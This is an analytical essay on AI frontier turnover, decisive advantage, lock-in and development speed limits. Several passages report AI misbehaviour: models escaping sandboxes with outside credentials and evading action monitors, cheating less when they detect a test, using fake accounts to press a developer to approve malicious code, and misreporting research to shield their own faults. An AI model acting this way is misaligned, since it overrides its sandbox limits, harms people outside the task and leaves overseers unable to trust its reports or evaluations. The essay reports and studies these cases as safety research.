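Automated researchers may favour existing methods. The transformer and its usual training methods are by far the best documented in the literature they learned from, so they may keep suggesting variations on them. Nobody has measured how strong this tendency is, and a developer could counter it by telling some agents to look only at unfamiliar designs. That would be harder if the agents' own flaws affected what they reported. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers didn't intend, could "poison" the development of its successors.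 For instance, a model asked to compare two safety methods might misreport the results of the one that would remove its own fault. Today's models sometimes misrepresent their work, though that doesn't show they are trying to protect their flaws.

A model can also pass on a subtle bias unintentionally if it generates training data for the next one. Developers fix many faults between generations, but only if somebody notices them.

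Bad earlier choices may become harder to notice as people do less of the research. Chan and colleagues think people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. An engineer who has never trained a model by hand may not recognise a strange result, or know which alternatives earlier researchers abandoned for reasons that no longer apply. Something like this may be starting among people who decompile games. The administrator of decomp.dev could no longer tell which projects were led by people and which were done by AI, and closed the site where decompilers had worked together.

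## Whether one actor could gain an advantage that ends competition

If enough of the leader's progress stays private, its lead can grow for years, but competition ends only when rivals can no longer catch up or resist. A country or an alliance might gain such an advantage, most plausibly if AI advances speed up further advances and little of that progress leaks to rivals. A single company would find it much harder without government backing. Even if an actor gained this advantage, it might last only a few years unless the actor used it to secure something more durable than better software.

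### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the usual term, decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". It might never use the advantage, out of caution or principle. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the holder to be able to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. A state that could conquer the world this year but not in five years would meet only Bostrom's definition.

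Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether an advantage was decisive. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

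Nuclear weapons are now the main obstacle to military domination. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage even over a nuclear power. Two guests Luisa Rodriguez interviewed were much more doubtful. They pointed out that nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target, and that some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. They thought hacking the networks that connect leaders to their weapons was more plausible, but an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, because a strike that destroyed 95% of an enemy's 400 warheads would still leave 20.

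An AI lead would therefore have to be large to end competition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour a race tend to imagine some level of AI that defeats anyone even one level behind, when victory may instead take something like level 30 against level 15. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China wouldn't make the United States supreme if Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good. At ten times today's pace of progress, a week's lead would be worth less than three ECI points.

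### How an economic lead could feed on itself

An actor might also win gradually, by becoming so much richer that its rivals can't compete. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines such an advantage as a state in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap between a leader and a follower, until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance in time.

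Sytsma's model has two blocs and tracks four gaps between them:

- technology, T: how good each bloc's AI is;
- deployment, D: how much work AI does in each economy;
- hardware, H: the chips and data centres available to run it;
- capital: everything else that production needs, such as factories.

The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The leader starts with an outside push, such as better research facilities, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

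change in T = βD − pT

change in D = ρT − qD.

Here β is how much a developer learns from wider deployment, and ρ is how strongly improvements in AI encourage deployment. The gaps would close by themselves at rates p and q, p through copying and q mostly through imitation and market saturation. If p is 0.14, half of the technology gap disappears in five years.

The gaps keep widening if

βρ > pq.

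Suppose p and q are both 0.2, so pq is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though rivals copy its technology quickly. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. An intelligence explosion corresponds to a negative p, where the technology gap itself causes further widening, so the leader pulls away whatever the values of β and ρ.

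Scarce hardware changes the condition, because the leader learns only from the AI it has enough chips to run. It can spend its extra income on more hardware, at a rate μ, while the hardware gap fades at a rate s. If other capital adjusts quickly, the main condition for widening gaps is then

βμ > p(s − μ).

A chip shortage can protect the follower at first and later protect the leader, as one of Sytsma's scenarios shows. It sets p, q and s to 0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ (0.08) exceeds pq (0.0225), so the leader pulls away. With scarce hardware, βμ (0.01) is less than p(s − μ) (0.015), so the follower catches up. But if the leader reinvests twice as much while hardware is scarce, those two figures become 0.02 and 0.0075, and the gap widens again.

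The capital gap affects how soon a lead in AI becomes a lead in income. If AI makes the leader's workforce twice as productive and new factories can be built instantly, the leader's income per person is twice the follower's. If factories take years to build, it is initially only about 1.6 times the follower's. The model's four cases combine fast or slow capital with plentiful or scarce hardware.

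| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | The technology–deployment loop decides whether gaps widen | The leader's ability to buy more hardware decides |
| Slow capital | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Technology, hardware and capital reinforce one another with delays |

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He counted how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If the two started equal, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to get that far ahead. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest initial push.

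| Initial push | Capital | Gaps closing | Gaps widening, but less than 100-fold | At least 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Over all 4,000 runs, the follower caught up in about 21% and fell 100-fold behind in about 51%. In the remaining 28%, the gaps widened mildly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only 30% richer, an advantage that would matter but that few people would call domination. A longer push made 100-fold gaps more common but barely changed how often the gaps widened.

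Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and two came from the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produces an extreme run by itself because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of chips. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. The model supports this, although only 82 of the extreme runs had no explosion.

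The 51% figure depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The technology gap's own growth rate could fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal probability, so about 62% of the runs, or 2,500, should have included an explosion. Roughly 78% of those reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If only a quarter of the runs had included an explosion, the overall figure would have been closer to 24%.

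The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma derives it from Forethought's work on automated research, assuming for simplicity that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying and leaks. The calculation gives the amount by which the logarithmic gap would widen in a year, but the model treats that amount as the gap's compound growth rate. As a result, the model widens small leads more slowly than the calculation implies, and large leads faster.

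### Stopping the leader in time

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower cuts off the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its infrastructure construction. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often the strong version of each policy prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have had such a gap.

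| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs. Starting strong denial earlier raised its success rate against an explosion to about 25%, because the gap was still smaller. There may also be little time to act. Sytsma's article about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach the 100-fold gap of about ten years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took only three years.

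Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy matters more than its strength. This fits the runs with an explosion better than the runs without one. In the runs without one, strengthening denial from weak to strong at the same fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30% to 93%, and strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

A real follower may be unable to do any of this. The model changes the leader's rates but doesn't specify how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's chip supply. At present the leader, the United States, restricts chip exports to the follower, China.

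The model also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers, so the leader never runs out of labour as long as it can run more AI. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that loops involving deployment are weaker while human work still matters, but a decisive advantage remains possible. He also assumes that AI does what its operators intend, and leaves out alliances and most trade.

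The assumption of constant catch-up rates may matter more. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster the further behind they fell, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a very large but finite size. The simulations are therefore more useful for identifying which feedback loops to watch than for estimating the odds of domination.

### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could win through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. If both grow at 3% a year, the one that is two years behind is always about 6% smaller.

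Davidson thinks advanced AI could make growth itself accelerate. An economy could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output and so more AI and robots. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly output speeds up growth. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1 and k is 0.05, so it initially grows at 5% a year. The follower takes exactly the same path two years later.

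| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 4 | 2.86 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 19 | 20 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 19.8 | 100 | 9.09 | 11 |

The follower is never more than two years behind, but by the end the leader produces eleven times as much. The equation gives infinite output in year 20, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

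Trade weakens the argument. If a country with 25% of world output entered this kind of growth alone, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or trading bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%.

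A country that left the world market would lose access to goods it doesn't make itself. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to make the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy would soon be doubling every year, or might threaten to leave to get better terms.

He finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as China and Japan did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would also help them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company would make a lot of money by, for example, showing German factories how to build robots. Engineers in Germany could then take those robots apart.

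To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a while. Davidson thinks such an attempt is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip export controls to exclude authoritarian countries from advanced AI. A small group that had seized power might also try. He is unsure whether either could stop technology from spreading, and calls the whole argument speculative.

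Members of a winning bloc would also have reason to fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal participants can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology might still hold an alliance together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

### Companies and countries

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agrees that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he doubts that a smaller organisation such as a company could do the same.

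In the 2014 discussion that KatjaGrace led, Christiano gave reasons to doubt that one project could gain such an advantage. If a project with a $1 billion budget became 10,000 times as productive, its output would be worth $10 trillion, still only a modest fraction of world output. The leading companies have grown since then, and Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026 would have to grow about 150-fold to reach that figure. But Christiano also thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to defeat the states around it. That objection still largely holds, because the company's data centres are all in some state's territory.

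According to Davidson, a company trying to end competition would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half the world's physical capital before a rival automated its own research. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion in physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that physical capital would initially double about once a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first, but he still thinks the company would be unlikely to succeed.

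Kokotajlo replies that a company doesn't have to defeat a government if it can take one over, for instance through lobbying that AI makes far more effective. AI that the company built might already control the company. This is a better argument than one in which a company fights the US Army, because small groups have often gained control of large states. Anyone who only compares the resources of companies and governments could therefore miss the danger.

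### Rivals that strike first

*Against racing to AGI* points out that if a rival seems about to gain a decisive advantage, other states may have a very strong incentive to attack the rival's AI projects. Sabotage might be enough, since few organisations could protect their computers against a major state's best hackers.

A state could start a war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers it very unclear whether one is possible, but argues that foreign governments might still fear that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival.

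Pre-emption works best against a visible project with a clear end point. An economy that grows a little faster each year is not conspicuous and has no such end point, and it may be too strong to attack by the time its rivals are alarmed. However, Davidson's argument deliberately leaves out military intervention, and rivals would almost certainly notice a country that already had half the world's output and was shutting others out of its technology.

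### Making an advantage permanent

A lead in technology ends once there is nothing left to discover and followers catch up. Suppose both economies in the table stop growing at an output of 100. The leader reaches that limit in year 19.8 and the follower reaches it in year 21.8, which closes an elevenfold gap in two years. The same applies to software, because a follower with similar hardware can reach the same limits later. To stay ahead, the leader has to use those two years to gain something its rivals can't copy.

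Davidson suggests that one actor could gain a lasting advantage by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than any country has now. If the leader had 90% of world output and claimed 90% of that energy, it could keep its share even after everyone else had learned to build the same machines. However, rivals might not let it claim that much.

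The leader could also use its temporary power to set up an institution that never changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that AI able to do all human work would make this feasible. An AI could store a precise record of the institution's values, protected by digital error correction and copies in many places, and automated staff could act on them.

The staff might still drift as they learned. For important decisions, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask it what to do. It could also consult many copies with different experience and take a majority vote. If it had unchallenged economic and military power, it could watch for anyone building a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction. The three authors think such an institution could last for millions of years.

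They claim only that this is feasible. It would require making AI reliably pursue the intended values, which nobody yet knows how to do, but they expect a solution to be possible with enough time and effort. They think that if developers kept building stronger AI without one, misaligned AI might end up in charge, which would also end competition among people.

Permanent enforcement may not need a single winner. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and design their military and police AIs to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's systems. The treaty could then outlast both governments.

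MacAskill also argues that an actor could gain permanent control without starting with all the technology it requires. A world government might at first be able to secure its power for only ten years. If it used those years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40, it would have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and that the first period is 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the last. It has a 73% chance of lasting through the first three periods (70 years) and a 35% chance of lasting through the first ten (more than 10,000 years). If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 81%.

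MacAskill's argument is weakest for the first few periods. Many rulers have tried to entrench themselves, and those who succeeded for ten years often failed to make their hold on power any more secure for the next 20. His example also begins with a world government, so someone must already have overcome or united the competing powers. The argument explains how a short period of dominance could become permanent better than it explains how anyone would achieve dominance.

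A dominant power could keep replacing its technology, or it could stop technological progress if it feared that new ideas would change its values. Either way, outsiders could no longer replace that power. Under an AI-enforced constitution, each new model would have to satisfy a copy of the original AI before taking over any important work, so models could turn over very quickly without the rules changing.

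## How turnover compares with the speed of rising stakes

A redesign takes months even when AI has made it cheap, and that delay matters more the further capability advances in the meantime. People usually count turnover in replacements per month. If the danger from a faulty model grows with what the model can do, it makes more sense to count replacements per fixed amount of capability gained. By that measure, turnover would fall by nine-tenths if leading models kept changing every seven weeks but each change brought ten times as large a gain in capability.

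### Counting by capability

If AI models keep being replaced at the same rate but the stakes rise ten times as fast, the stakes will rise ten times as much between one replacement and the next.

For AI, the ECI can stand in for distance. The top score now rises by 14 points a year, and Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at only 6. Both figures are straight lines fitted through the models that set a new record for their type. During a median lead of seven weeks, the frontier therefore advances by

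14 × 7/52 ≈ 1.9 points,

which means about five replacements for every ten points. If progress ran ten times as fast and leads still lasted seven weeks, each lead would span 19 points, or 70 weeks of progress at today's pace.

Larger steps are a problem because some dangers may begin at a threshold. Suppose models become able to do serious harm somewhere within the next ten points. With steps of 1.9 points, people would see about five new leaders over that range and could notice that each was a little more dangerous than the last. With steps of 19 points, the next leader could be well past the threshold even if the current one is harmless.

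Replacements per month is still the right measure for harm that builds up over time. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does about twice as much damage in two months as in one, however fast frontier models are improving.

Progress has already sped up once, so there is some evidence of how turnover responds. Epoch AI's top score rose by 10.5 points over five replacements from GPT-4 to o1-mini, and by 25.8 points over twelve from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Both work out to a little over two points per replacement. Progress roughly doubled in speed between the two periods, and the average time between replacements halved, from 110 days to 53. However, this match depends on counting o1-mini's own 6.6-point jump in the first period. If it is counted in the second, the gain per replacement rises from about one point to 2.5, so turnover may have sped up less than progress did.

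The leading developer changed only five times between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, or about once every five points, and the basic method, reasoning before answering, didn't change.

### The same calculation with task lengths

ECI points are abstract, so it helps to repeat the calculation with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, it found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161). The table shows how the rate depends on the starting date.

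| Period | Doubling time | Growth in task length over seven weeks | The same, with progress ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 19% | 5.7-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 30% | 13-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 46% | 45-fold |

If a leading model can handle eight-hour tasks, then on the middle row its replacement seven weeks later would handle tasks of about ten hours. If task length grew ten times as fast, the replacement would handle tasks of about 107 hours, nearly three working weeks. Someone who had learned to supervise the first model by checking its work at the end of each day would find that routine of little use with a 107-hour model.

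The ECI and METR's time horizon agree fairly well on the speed of progress. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 130 days. But METR's rate depends on which tasks it uses. On the older, smaller set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the time horizon measures past progress better than it measures the abilities of the newest models.

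A tenfold acceleration is hypothetical, but it is close to a scenario that Chan and colleagues describe, in which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would eventually take about five weeks. A seven-week lead would then cover more than a year of progress at today's pace. A smaller acceleration may already be under way. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. If the whole frontier sped up by the same factor, a seven-week lead would span 3.6 points.

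### Delays that don't shrink

Turnover would speed up in step with progress if everything that separates one leading model from the next sped up equally. Some of it probably won't. Suppose that F weeks of the present seven are fixed and the other V weeks shrink as progress accelerates. If progress becomes k times as fast, a lead lasts F + V/k weeks and spans

(14/52) × (kF + V) points.

The table gives the results for k = 10.

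| Fixed part of the seven weeks | Length of a lead | Points per lead | Replacements per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 2 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 weeks | 4.3 weeks | 11.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 18.8 | 0.5 |

A fixed two weeks, about as long as careful testing takes now, is enough to cut turnover per point by more than two-thirds. METR says one time-horizon evaluation typically needs at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people check the runs in which a model may have cheated. Better tools could shorten the repairs. Human review is harder to speed up without giving some of it to AI, whose work would then need checking too.

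Developers can also save time by testing less. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers were getting far less time with models before release. Cutting tests lets developers keep replacing models quickly, but makes each new model less likely to be safer than the one it replaces.

Training is another slow step, but developers can still replace one another every seven weeks because their training runs overlap. The overlap does less to speed up corrections. If users find a fault a month after a model comes out, its successor may already be in training, and the fix has to wait for the model after that unless a later stage of training can correct the fault.

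Lawmaking is even slower. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. If passing a law in response to a problem took two years, AI capabilities would rise 28 ECI points in that time, slightly more than the difference between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5.

Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, where both could move at the speed of AI. In biology, they expect defence to lag. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one at a time.

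### When a new model keeps an old fault

A new leading model corrects its predecessor's fault only if someone has noticed the fault and understood it well enough to remove it, and the new model hasn't inherited it. One improvement came rapidly in 2026, but the events of that year also give several reasons to be careful about how much to infer from it.

Help Net Security reported in November 2026 on how often Anthropic's models broke out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain them. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Nearly all the improvement came within four months of Mythos 5's release, a period in which models gain about four ECI points at the current rate. This is the best recent example of turnover working as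 its defenders hope. At ten times today's pace, models would have gained about 42 points in the same four months.

The newer models' results may partly reflect a better ability to spot tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits. In 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

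A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

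Suppose a model behaved that way in its developer's own tests and recognised nine out of ten of them. The developer would measure a cheating rate of

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% ≈ 10%,

although the rate in ordinary use was 34%. Even so, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the extra line, so some of the improvement looks real. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

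Understanding a fault can take longer than noticing it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI published its first report on 4 August. AISI and Anthropic published their investigations of the causes 80 days later, on 23 October, a gap longer than the median lead.

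Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but on invalid grounds, according to Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Making the tests more realistic might therefore not have been enough to fix the fault. Even after the investigations, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

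Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced problems in models from other developers, so a customer who switched from Mythos 5 to a rival's model would have reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

A common safeguard is to have a second AI watch what a model does, or read its written reasoning, and step in before it causes harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked how well this works in AISI's tests of new models. They found that many of the properties this safeguard depends on are weakening in newer models, some faster than they had expected.

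Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models tested was about six minutes. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox in 45% of its attempts without alerting a monitor that was shown only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model of undisclosed origin escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

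Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported similar declines in their own models. These declines weaken the case that frequent replacement corrects mistakes, because developers have to notice mistakes before they can correct them. They don't cancel out the fall in sandbox violations, since a model can misbehave less often and also be harder to catch when it does. The AISI results suggest that Mythos 5.2 may be such a model.

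### Slowing down on purpose

If corrections can't speed up enough, developers could slow progress to fit more corrections into each step. In September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities. That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

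The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which describes the shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei said the company might lengthen it later.

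A fixed wait slows fast progress much more than slow progress. Suppose each generation of models gains 14 points and a developer needs each one to build the next. At ten times today's pace, a generation takes 37 days. The table adds the wait to those 37 days and assumes that leads still last seven weeks.

| Wait | Time per generation | Pace compared with today | Points per lead |
|---|---|---|---|
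| None | 37 days | 10 times | 19 |
| 14 days | 51 days | 7.2 times | 14 |
| 60 days | 97 days | 3.8 times | 7 |
| 90 days | 127 days | 2.9 times | 5 |

A 90-day wait would more than triple the number of replacements per point in this example. If the same 14-point gain took a year, as it does now, the wait would slow progress by only about a fifth.

The real effect would probably be smaller. Staff could keep doing research with the previous model during the wait, and a developer could respond by making each generation a bigger step. With 28 points per generation, the 90-day wait would still allow 4.5 times today's pace. A regulator would also have to decide when an improved version of an old model counts as new.

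How a company uses a delay matters as much as how long the delay lasts. Fourteen days would barely cover one METR evaluation and would leave no time to fix the problems it found. Ninety days would allow testing, some repairs and retesting, but not a full training run. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this had let the company move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a lot of fixes in the time it takes to make about 1.6 points of progress, but software faults are easier to find and repair than faults in a model's behaviour.

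### Whom a speed limit would favour

Critics object that leading companies could use such rules to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition can push companies to take risks, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing the race.

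This objection mostly doesn't apply to the waiting period on its own. If every developer has to wait equally long, a follower three months behind stays three months behind, but slower progress makes the gap in capability smaller. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lag is a gap of 35 points. At 2.9 times, it is a gap of about 10, which a good new method could plausibly close. If the wait applied only to models more capable than any before them, followers would be exempt until they caught up with the leader, so the rule would help them.

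Amodei's other proposals are more likely to protect incumbents. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators probably cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they take a bigger share of the small developer's budget. A threshold based on capability could spare newcomers these costs at first, but newcomers would have to start paying just as they became serious challengers.

Amodei's strategy also gives him a reason to want Anthropic to stay ahead. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts good safety practices attracts staff and customers until its rivals copy it. He writes that this works best for the leading company, though to some extent for others too. A rule that let a less careful rival overtake Anthropic would weaken the strategy, so he has reasons of principle as well as profit to prefer rules that avoid this.

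An independent regulator would judge better how long the wait should be, but it might need to change it within weeks if progress suddenly accelerated. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. That would avoid having to pass a law during an acceleration, but it would mean writing the rules now, when the companies with the most to gain from them also know the most about the technology.

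## What signs would show turnover slowing

Measures that governments prepare in advance are useful only if someone can tell when to activate them. The most obvious sign that turnover is slowing would be a model that stays at the top of the rankings for many months, but this would probably come late and might never appear if a company's growing lead were private. Earlier signs exist, but they are mostly hidden from outsiders.

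### Eight indicators

Nobody has agreed on thresholds for these indicators, so the changes listed here are rough judgements.

| Indicator | What it measures | Present value | Change that would count | Innocent cause of the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time a model leads | How soon a higher-scoring model replaces the leading one | Median of about seven weeks | One lead of five months, or five in a row averaging over ten weeks | Tests too easy to separate the newest models |
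| Developers within three months of the frontier | How many companies could plausibly lead next | Three in October 2026 | Only one for six months | Rivals are between releases |
| Entry of new frontier developers | Whether outsiders can still join | No first-time leader since Google in March 2025 | Well-funded newcomers try for two years and none gets within six months | Newcomers prefer specialised products |
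| Follower lag | How long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones | About four months on average | An average above eight months on the same index | A new method has just appeared and followers are still copying it |
| Leaders' compute share | How much of the world's AI compute the leading developers use | About 38–51% for the top five at the end of 2025 | Two developers above 40% between them | The leaders are serving more customers, not doing more research |
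| Gap between internal and released models | How far the leaders are ahead of what the public can use | Weeks to months in known cases | A gap that grows with each release | Longer safety tests, or too few chips to serve customers |
| In-house share of research progress | How much of the leader's progress rivals don't get | Unknown for automated research | More than about a third | Rivals make the same discoveries in secret |
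| Time needed to replace a core method | How soon the leading companies adopt a better method | About six months for reasoning models | A clearly better method still unused after two years | Nobody has found a better method |

The number of developers near the frontier can be misleading because a developer waiting for its next large release can look as if it has dropped out. A developer is within three months of the frontier if its best model matches the top score of three months earlier. In mid-June 2026 that score was GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.91 points, and of the three usual leaders only OpenAI and Anthropic had beaten it, according to Epoch AI's scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 155.07, which the frontier had passed in early February. Google was between large releases in June, and by 23 October its Gemini 4 Argon was only three points behind the leaders, or about eleven weeks at 14 points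 a year.

Anthropic also seemed to be falling behind in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.62, which GPT-5 had surpassed at least three and a half months earlier. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI less than seven months after Opus 4.5.

Entry is similarly hard to judge, because a rich company can return after poor results. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was nearly seven months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2025. Muse Spark, which Meta released a year later, was about four months behind. This is some evidence that a company with Meta's money can still join the leading group, but it is weak evidence about a start-up's chances.

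The six-month figure for replacing a method comes from a single case. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by late March 2025 Anthropic and Google both had flagship models that reasoned before answering.

### How long a lead would be surprising

The first indicator has enough data for a statistical test. The simplest model assumes that a new leader is equally likely to arrive on any day, however long the current one has led. If the median lead is seven weeks, the chance that a lead lasts more than t weeks is

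2^(−t/7).

For half a year, or 26 weeks, that is 7.6%. The chance that at least one of 17 leads lasts that long is

1 − (1 − 0.076)^17 ≈ 74%.

A half-year lead would therefore be no evidence of a slowdown. The figures for a one-year lead are 0.6% and about 9%, so even a lead that long could be luck.

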